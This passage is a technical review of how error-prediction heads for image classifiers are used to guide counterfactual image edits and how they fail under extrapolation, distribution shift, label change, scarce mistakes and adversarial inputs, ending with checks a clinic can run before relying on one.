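Hase and colleagues address this problem by adding a masked copy of each input to the training data, with the same label. In six text-classification tasks, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the classifiers much more robust to masking. The same approach could work for PRoFILE, since the head would then learn from the classifier's real losses on masked images.

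### Editing an image until the answer changes

A counterfactual is an image edited to change the classifier's answer, for example from melanoma to nevus. The simplest way to make one is to adjust the pixels directly. This often produces an adversarial example, in which the changes that flip the answer are too small or too scattered for people to notice, so a doctor would learn nothing from them about how the two diagnoses differ.

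In the 2020 study of edited lesion images, Narayanaswamy and colleagues tried to prevent this with a deep image prior, an untrained convolutional network that turns random noise into an image. The program adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels, and the network's structure favours natural-looking images. The prior alone still produced adversarial examples, with changes almost always outside the lesion. When they added a penalty for deviating from a target predicted loss, the changes moved to the lesion and affected features that clinicians use, such as its border and colour.

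They also used the prior to reconstruct images from the classifier's features. When a lesion image was cropped or blurred, the prior alone reproduced the damage, while adding the penalty produced a more realistic lesion. For undamaged images, the penalty improved the reconstruction by only 0.5 to 1 decibel. The only evidence on counterfactuals is example pictures.

### DISC's three-part objective

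DISC extends this design. It needs neither the training images nor a pretrained generative model, which could be useful if a hospital can share a classifier but not its patients' photographs. But the DEP version needs an error head, so the hospital must have trained one with the classifier.

The program searches for an edited image x̄ that minimises

λ₁ · Σₗ d(Ψₗ(x̄), Ψₗ(x)) + λ₂ · |G(x̄) − s*| + λ₃ · CE(F(x̄), ȳ).

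- The first term keeps the edited image similar to the original *x*. It adds up the distances *d* between their features Ψₗ at several layers of the classifier.
- The second keeps the image plausible by holding the head's output G(x̄) near a low target *s\**.
- The third is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output F(x̄) and the desired class ȳ, so it falls as the classifier becomes more confident in that class.

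The weights λ set the balance among the three. A ranking head has no fixed scale, so a sensible target would come from its outputs on real images.

As an alternative to the deep image prior, Thiagarajan and colleagues used an implicit neural representation (INR), a network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. With either generator, the search proceeds in rounds. According to *Supplementary*, the appendix to the DISC paper, the program adjusts only some of the generator's layers at first. After each round, it starts adjusting another layer and reduces λ₁, which allows larger changes.

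### Results with and without the head

To test the edited images, Thiagarajan and colleagues trained a second classifier on real images of one class and edited images that were supposed to show the other. They then measured how far its accuracy on real test images fell below the original classifier's, so a gap of 0.26 means 26 percentage points. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the program edited 5,000 unsmiling faces to look like smiling ones. For ISIC 2018, it edited 800 melanomas to look like nevi.

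The table also gives the share of the image covered by a box around all the visible changes. Total variation is a simpler prior that favours smooth patches.

| Image prior | Head's penalty | Accuracy gap, CelebA | Accuracy gap, ISIC 2018 | Changed area, CelebA | Changed area, ISIC 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | no | 0.31 (±0.05) | 0.32 (±0.13) | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Deep image prior | no | 0.23 (±0.03) | 0.28 (±0.15) | 0.29 | 0.32 |
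| Deep image prior | yes | 0.15 (±0.04) | 0.17 (±0.05) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| INR | no | 0.26 (±0.06) | 0.25 (±0.12) | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| INR | yes | 0.08 (±0.03) | 0.11 (±0.01) | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Adding the penalty to the INR reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.08 on CelebA and from 0.25 to 0.11 on ISIC 2018. It also concentrated the changes in a smaller area, which in the example faces was around the mouth and cheeks. The improvement on skin lesions is less certain because the results without the penalty varied widely.

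A small accuracy gap doesn't prove that the images look right. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made nearly invisible changes to images so that a classifier would assign them to randomly chosen classes. They then trained new classifiers on these images with the chosen classes as labels, which would look wrong to a person. On real test images from a subset of ImageNet, a new classifier was 87.9% accurate, compared with 96.6% after ordinary training. That gap of about 0.09 is close to DISC's best result. On CIFAR-10 the gap was much larger, with accuracies of 63.3% and 95.3%.

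Ilyas and colleagues conclude that real images contain patterns that predict the class but that people can't see. Edits that added only such patterns could also reduce DISC's accuracy gap. The gap is better at exposing edits that exploit the quirks of a single network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls these adversarial bugs and confirms that training on them doesn't generalise to real test images. They can be spotted by randomly flipping, cropping, rotating and recolouring the images. After these changes, the attacked classifier returned to the original label about 86% of the time, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their new label about 95% of the time.

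Even without the penalty, DISC's third term rewards the classifier's confidence in the new class. Adding the head still improved the result, which suggests only that the head's gradient contains information about the training data that this term doesn't supply.

The search needs only a useful slope near the image it is editing, so this doesn't measure detection accuracy. A head could give every bowel slide a lower score than every lesion, and so fail completely as a detector, but still guide small edits to a lesion in the right direction. Conversely, a perfect detector that outputs exactly 0 for familiar images and 1 for all others would give the search no slope to follow.

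### The DUQ alternative

Thiagarajan and colleagues also tried replacing the head with deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which was compared with DEUP earlier. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced DUQ, which represents each class by a centroid, a typical point in feature space. The similarity K between an image and a centroid is 1 when they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. DUQ treats an image far from every centroid as uncertain. A gradient penalty during training keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input, so that unfamiliar images don't get the same features as familiar ones.

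In DISC, the DUQ penalty is

max(0, K_source − K_target + 0.5),

where the source is the image's original class and the target is the desired one. In the example faces, this changed little compared with having no penalty. Thiagarajan and colleagues conclude that DUQ can't detect mild shifts, although it works for extreme ones. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, give some support to this view. They found that methods of this type detect out-of-distribution data well but are poorly calibrated when a shift is gradual.

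The formula suggests another explanation. If an edited face has a similarity of 0.55 to the smiling centroid and 0.05 to the unsmiling one, the penalty is zero, though the face may be far from both. The penalty rewards a change of class, which the third term of the objective already does, and doesn't use DUQ's measure of uncertainty. DUQ can also be hard to train. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until the gradient penalty was replaced. The DISC table has no results for DUQ, so the pictures are the only evidence for the comparison.

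### Why a search can exploit the head

Suppose 1,000 possible edits all have an expected loss of 1.0, and the head's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest predicted loss will typically be about 0.03. The head's predictions are correct on average, but a program that picks the edit with the lowest prediction selects the largest underestimate. Following the gradient makes this worse because it leads directly towards such errors rather than finding them by chance.

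*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of changing an image of a handwritten digit to make a classifier less uncertain about it, using an uncertainty score other than predicted error. Changing the pixels in the direction that lowered the score fastest produced a noisy image that the classifier was confident about. The paper's own method searches the latent space of a generative model, adjusting a compact set of numbers from which the model can produce realistic images. This produced a plausible digit. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also searches a latent space, adjusting the numbers until the classifier's output reaches the desired value.

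DISC has several safeguards against this kind of exploitation. Its plausibility term penalises outputs below the target as well as above it, so an extremely low predicted loss brings no benefit. The generator makes some unnatural images harder to produce, the first term keeps the result close to a real photograph, and the search allows large changes only gradually. But the classifier and the head share the features that the first term compares, so an edit that exploits a weakness in those features could satisfy all three terms.

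Other work suggests stronger protection. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) searches for inputs that a learned model scores too highly and trains the model to score them lower. For an error head, this would mean training it to predict a higher loss on images where a search had pushed the predicted loss too low. Too much of this training would also distort the scores of ordinary images. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) uses an ensemble of classifiers and no generative model. An edit has to work on several networks, which makes it harder to exploit the quirks of one, but training and running an ensemble takes more compute.

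A pretrained generative model still produces more realistic images when one is available. Thiagarajan and colleagues report in their appendix that a generative adversarial network pretrained to produce realistic images gave better image quality than DISC. Antorán and colleagues used a separate generative model to check whether each edited input was plausible and whether its uncertainty had really fallen. DISC's second classifier can partly replace such a check because it is a separate network, but it evaluates a whole set of edited images and can't show whether any single one is realistic.

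## Where and why do error predictors fail?

The error head can be badly wrong on ordinary images, as well as on images reached by a search like DISC's. For example, a new camera, a disease missing from the training data or a change in diagnostic criteria can raise a classifier's real loss while the predicted loss stays low.

### Scores outside the training range

An error head learns from the same images as its classifier, so its training doesn't determine its output on unfamiliar ones. For example, a simple head might compute a weighted sum of two features, with weights of 2 and −1. In the training images, the second feature ranges from 0 to 0.4, and higher values go with lower losses, so its weight is negative. A familiar lesion with features (0.5, 0.2) gets a score of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.8. A photograph from a new camera has features (0.5, 1.5) and gets 2 × 0.5 − 1.5, or −0.5. The head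 ranks the unfamiliar image as less error-prone because it extends a trend from the training images far beyond their range.

Large networks often extrapolate less erratically. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found on eight datasets that a network's outputs tend to approach a constant as its inputs become less familiar. The constant is usually close to the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training data. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they traced the effect to the later layers. The features of unfamiliar images match those layers' weights less well, so the signal shrinks and the fixed bias terms dominate the output.

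This drift towards a constant output helps softmax confidence, which falls as the class probabilities even out, but it could hurt an error head. With squared error, the constant that minimises the head's training loss is the classifier's average loss on the training images. If a ten-class classifier finishes training with an average loss of 0.05, its output on a completely unfamiliar image might drift to 10% for every class, giving a loss of 2.30 whatever the label. The head's predicted loss would drift to 0.05. With the ranking loss, every constant output has the same penalty, so the objective doesn't determine where the score ends up.

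Kang and colleagues didn't test error heads, and the PRoFILE experiment shows that predicted loss can rise, as it should, when photographs are corrupted. But an error head that works on moderately blurred images may not work on images less like its training data.

Their remedy is to make the default output cautious. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, each class is right 10% of the time, so the average reward for choosing it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5. As images became noisier, the predicted rewards for all classes approached −3.5, and the system declined to answer more often. On four datasets, the system earned more reward than an ordinary classifier, and the gap widened as the shift grew.

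The comparison favours the reward predictor, because the ordinary classifier had no confidence threshold, so it almost never declined. The reward predictor also needs a reward for every possible answer. Each CIFAR-10 image gives it nine wrong answers to learn from, whereas a DEP head learns only from the classifier's outputs, which are mostly right by the end of training.

### An error predictor tested on missing ranges

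*PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023), which two of DEP's developers later worked on, directly tested an error predictor outside its training range. It compared failure detectors for regression networks, which predict a number instead of a class. One of the detectors was DEUP, which trains a separate error predictor. In the "gaps" version of each task, the training data left out examples whose true values fell between the 30th and 60th percentiles. In the "tails" version, it left out those above the 70th. The test data covered the full range.

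The table shows the false-negative rate: of the examples rated as familiar or low-risk, the share whose real error was among the highest 20%. Random ratings would give about 20%. PAGER is the new method, and the table shows its faster version.

| Task | Gaps, DEUP | Gaps, PAGER | Tails, DEUP | Tails, PAGER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levy (a test function with many local minima) | 9.25% | 10.86% | 7.34% | 4.56% |
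| Airfoil | 8.81% | 0.75% | 11.28% | 1.94% |
| Kinematics of a robot arm | 17.58% | 6.42% | 14.39% | 8.02% |
| Boston house prices | 11.46% | 6.25% | 2.11% | 1.05% |
| Drug–target interactions | 16.51% | 9.26% | 19.23% | 6.67% |

DEUP's low-risk ratings were hardly better than random on the drug data with missing tails. On a rapidly oscillating function of one variable, its false-negative rate was 27.13%, worse than random. It did much better on house prices. These results come from a separate predictor on regression tasks and don't measure how a DEP head would perform.

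PAGER trains the regression network to predict from a reference example and the difference between that example and the new input. It repeats the prediction with several references and measures uncertainty by the spread of the answers. It then uses the new input as the reference to predict training examples, whose true values are known. Large errors on these examples suggest that the input doesn't fit the training data. PAGER rates an input as high-risk when both the uncertainty and these errors are high.

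The method requires a network trained this way, or at least a new output layer, and it needs training examples at run time. By default, it rates inputs relative to the rest of the batch, counting the lowest quarter of values on each measure as low, so some predictions could get a low-risk rating even if every prediction in the batch were badly wrong.

Extra labelled data for calibration reduced DEUP's false-negative rate from 14.90% to 4.64% on a task of predicting how far a CIFAR-10 image had been rotated, and from 19.23% to 12.95% on the drug data with missing tails. But Thiagarajan and colleagues point out that labelled data representing a shift is often unavailable.

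*Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (2022) provides similar evidence from image classification. It predicts errors from an image's position in the classifier's feature space. After very large shifts, most failures came from images outside the region the developers had tested, and the method was less effective there. In many of its experiments on pedestrians, melanomas and animals, discarding the answers the method predicted to be wrong was no better than keeping every answer. When the classifier failed on at least 15% of images, the method helped in three of five cases.

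### Images with the same features

An unfamiliar image can also produce the same kind of features as familiar images. If two images have the same features at every layer the head uses, they get the same score, even if the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. For example, a network trained to separate moles from melanomas may not preserve details that matter only for a third disease.

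As Shin and Kim noted, small changes to a classifier's features affect softmax confidence along only one direction, which varies from image to image. The same is true of any score that is a single number, including a predicted loss. The four VGG-16 layers that Narayanaswamy and colleagues connected to their head have 128, 256, 512 and 512 feature maps. If the head averages each map, as Yoo and Kweon's does, it receives 1,408 numbers, and small changes in 1,407 directions hardly affect its output. Reading more layers therefore doesn't remove the problem, but it gives the head details that later layers discard, and the direction that affects its score can differ from the one that affects softmax confidence.

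A two-feature example shows the benefit of combining the two scores. If softmax confidence depends only on the first feature, and the head's predicted loss is minus the first feature plus half the second, then images with features (2, 0) and (2, 3) have the same confidence but predicted losses of −2 and −0.5. Images with features (2, 0) and (3, 2) both have a predicted loss of −2 but differ in confidence, so each score separates a pair that the other cannot. No combination of the scores can separate two images that differ only in a detail that neither feature records.

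Using a second model doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020), Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka estimated a classifier's error from its disagreement with check models, and also flagged individual answers on which the check model disagreed. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of mistakes found with the share of flags that were correct, ranged from 0.885 to 0.985 on digits and everyday objects. But a high F1 is easier to reach when mistakes are common, since flagging every answer gives 0.67 if half are wrong.

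Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, point out that a check model can repeat the classifier's mistakes. For example, a classifier gets 20 of 100 images wrong, and the check model gets the other 80 right but gives the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20. The two disagree on only eight images, so counting disagreements as errors gives an estimated accuracy of 92%, when the true accuracy is 80%.

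Chen and colleagues therefore use an ensemble that they retrain several times. In each round, they find new images on which most of the ensemble disagrees with the classifier and give each a provisional label different from the classifier's answer. They add these images to the next round of training with a small weight, so that the new ensemble keeps disagreeing with the classifier on them and may find further mistakes. On wildlife photographs, one version of the method reduced the error in the estimated accuracy by at least 70% compared with existing methods.

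The guarantee for this procedure requires the ensemble to be right on most images that the classifier gets right. The ensemble's members must also either be right or disagree with one another on the mistakes the procedure hasn't yet found. If all the networks lack the same information and make the same mistake, the procedure can't detect it. The procedure also needs the original training data, a batch of new images and repeated training, which is far more work than one pass through an error head.

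### Changed labels

A hypothetical clinic has 800 nevi and 200 melanomas, and each lesion is either dark or light. The dark lesions are 160 nevi and 160 melanomas, and the light ones are 640 nevi and 40 melanomas. A classifier that labels every dark lesion a melanoma and every light one a nevus makes 160 + 40 = 200 mistakes, an error rate of 20%.

If pathologists change their criteria and reclassify 64 of the light nevi as early melanomas, the error rate rises to 26.4%. This is a pure concept shift, so the images and the head's scores stay the same.

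Even when the images change, their new distribution may not determine the error rate. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* for someone who knows everything about the original data, including its labels, and everything about the new inputs except their labels. For an arbitrary classifier, that person can determine the accuracy on the new data if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels. So no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

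Suppose a second clinic has equal numbers of dark and light lesions. Under a covariate shift, a dark lesion is as likely to be a melanoma as before. Under a label shift, the proportions of the diagnoses change but each diagnosis looks the same as before, so 80% of melanomas and 20% of nevi are still dark.

| | First clinic | Second clinic, covariate shift | Second clinic, label shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
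| Share of lesions that are dark | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Melanomas among dark lesions | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Melanomas among light lesions | 6% | 6% | 20% |
| Classifier's error rate | 20% | 28% | 20% |

A perfect error predictor for the first clinic would predict a 50% chance of error for dark lesions and 6% for light ones. Its average prediction at the second clinic would be 28% under either shift. That is correct under the covariate shift, but under the label shift the real error rate is the same as at the first clinic. Averaging an error predictor's outputs therefore assumes a covariate shift. It also assumes that every kind of new image occurs in the original data, which may be false if there is a new disease or an unfamiliar camera.

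Error estimates may still be useful in practice, because the theorem allows any classifier and any shift, whereas real shifts may follow more regular patterns. Garg and colleagues propose a simple estimate, average thresholded confidence (ATC), that worked well on many real shifts. ATC chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out images below it equals the classifier's error rate on those images. If the classifier gets 20% of held-out images wrong and 20% have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 31% of new images then fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 31%. Garg and colleagues report that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but note that it must also fail on some shifts.

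### An error bound from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, accept that a guarantee for all shifts is impossible. They give an upper limit on the error that holds under one stated condition. For two labelling rules *f* and *g*, they define the disagreement discrepancy Δ(f, g) as how often the rules disagree on the new data minus how often they disagree on the original data. If y\* is the true labelling rule, then by definition

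error on new data = error on original data + Δ(f, y\*).

The last term is unknown because the new data have no labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with a value they can measure. They train a critic, a simple linear classifier that takes the original classifier's features or class scores as input. The critic learns to agree with the classifier on the original data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The condition is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on the new data is then at most

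error on original data + Δ(f, critic) + √[(n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / (2nm)],

where *n* and *m* are the numbers of original and new images used to measure the terms, and the square root allows for sampling error.

For example, if a classifier has an error rate of 6% on the original data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of original images and 20% of new ones, the discrepancy is 18 percentage points. With 5,000 images in each set and δ = 0.01, the sampling term adds 4.8 points, so the bound is 28.8%. With 500 images in each set, the sampling term is 15.2 points and the bound is 39.2%.

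The condition seems plausible because the critic is trained to make its discrepancy large, while nobody chose the true labels to make the classifier fail. But Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that the condition is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling terms, so the theorem doesn't derive the bound's reliability from a weaker assumption. The theorem is useful in practice because its condition is simple enough to suggest when the bound might fail.

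One such case is a classifier trained with domain-adversarial methods, which train it to give original and new images similar features. This makes it harder for a critic to agree with the classifier on one set and disagree on the other, so the critic's discrepancy can be too small. The results below are from 11 collections of images. Coverage is the share of shifts on which the real error was no higher than the predicted error, and the average gap is the mean absolute difference between the two, in percentage points.

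| Method | Coverage, other training | Average gap, other training | Coverage, domain-adversarial | Average gap, domain-adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average softmax confidence | 12% | 10.6 | 2% | 10.8 |
| ATC | 30% | 6.7 | 18% | 8.4 |
| Disagreement bound, class scores | 99% | 15.0 | 75% | 9.4 |
| Disagreement bound, features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |

ATC was the more accurate estimate, but it underestimated the error on 70% of the ordinary shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that this underestimation tends to grow as the true error increases. The safest version of the bound overstated the error by 28 points on average. When Rosenfeld and Garg added safety margins to the other estimates, the adjusted estimates fell somewhat short of the intended coverage on new datasets and had larger average gaps than the bound.

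The bound doesn't detect concept shift either. If the images keep the same distribution and only the correct labels change, a critic that disagrees with the classifier on the new images disagrees equally often on the original ones. Its discrepancy is about zero, and the bound stays near the old error rate. The bound also applies to a whole set of images, so a clinic can't use it to decide whether to trust one diagnosis.

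### Too few mistakes to learn from

When a classifier fits its training images almost perfectly, the head has few mistakes to learn from. If the classifier is 99% accurate on them, a batch of 128 images contains about 1.3 mistakes. Yoo and Kweon's procedure splits the batch into 64 pairs, so only one or two pairs include a wrong answer. The other 62 or 63 compare two right answers, and the ranking loss weights all pairs equally. The head can therefore mostly learn which right answers are slightly less confident.

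In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (2021), predictors trained on ConfidNet's target, the true class probability, rated every one of the classifier's wrong answers trustworthy. About 0.9% of the classifier's answers were wrong on MNIST and about 16% on ImageNet. On MNIST, a predictor that trusts every answer is right 99.1% of the time, so its overall accuracy looks excellent even though it detects no errors.

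This failure has more to do with the threshold than with the ranking. A wrong answer with a predicted true class probability of 0.6 counts as trustworthy if the threshold is 0.5, even if every right answer scores 0.9. ConfidNet ranked mistakes on MNIST better than softmax confidence did. A clinic using such a predictor should therefore choose the threshold on held-out data.

The proposed remedy, the steep slope loss, combines two steep curves that face in opposite directions to push the scores of right and wrong answers apart. According to the paper, predictors trained with this loss separate the two more consistently. But the target is only whether an answer is right, so the score doesn't estimate how large the loss will be. Corbière and colleagues found that this kind of target worked less well than a graded one on both CIFAR-10 and the CamVid road scenes.

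Holding out more data would supply more mistakes but leave fewer images to train the classifier. *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (2022) instead addresses both the shortage of mistakes and unfamiliar inputs with meta-learning, which is meant to train a predictor to cope with changed conditions. Like reweighting the mistakes, meta-learning can make better use of the available examples, but it can't supply kinds of mistakes that are missing from them.

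### Inputs crafted to mislead both networks

An attacker who controls the input may try to make the classifier wrong while keeping the predicted loss low. A DEP head is vulnerable because it shares the classifier's features, so one change to the image can affect both outputs. If the attack succeeds, an alarm that goes off only when the predicted loss is high will give no warning.

The DEP experiments described so far used natural images, random corruptions and edits meant to explain an answer, so they don't measure robustness to such an attacker. In the study of edited lesion images, a penalty on predicted loss discouraged adversarial edits, which suggests that a head may give a high score to some inputs crafted against the classifier alone. But the study reports no detection rate, and an attacker who takes the head into account is harder to stop.

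Good results on blurred or noisy images are also weak evidence that an error predictor will work on adversarial inputs. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial inputs were an exception to the drift towards a cautious constant prediction. Shin and Kim report consistent results on natural and corrupted images but leave adversarial settings to future work.

A monitor with its own network and training data would avoid sharing features with the classifier, but developers would have to build and maintain a second system. It would also be an incomplete defence. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks can learn predictive patterns that people can't see, and two networks trained on similar images may rely on the same ones. If attacks are a realistic threat, developers should test the classifier and the monitor together against attempts to mislead both, and measure the rate of undetected mistakes.

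### Checks before relying on a head

Most of these failures are cheap to look for. A clinic that plans to use an error head could run the following checks on its own data:

1. Rank held-out images by softmax confidence, by the head's score and by a combination of the two. If the combination finds no more mistakes than softmax confidence alone, the head adds nothing for triage.
2. Score some blank, heavily blurred and irrelevant images. The predicted losses should be higher than for almost all familiar images. If they fall in the middle or at the bottom, the head can't serve as an alarm for unfamiliar input.
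3. Leave one hospital, camera or diagnosis out of training, then test the classifier and head on it. This costs an extra training run, but it shows whether predicted loss rises when real loss does. It also allows a comparison with ATC, which needs no head.
4. Count the mistakes among the images the head rates safest. If 300 randomly chosen images from that group contain none, the error rate in the group is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. Thirty images without a mistake only put it below about 10%.
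5. Collect unlabelled images from the new site and compute the disagreement bound. If the bound exceeds the error rate the clinic can accept, the clinic should label some of the images before using the classifier there.
6. Keep labelling a random sample after deployment, including images with low scores. With 100 labels, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of three percentage points, so a rise to 20% would usually be visible. A clinic that labels only high-scoring images would miss a concept shift among the others, as well as any confident mistakes the head fails to flag.
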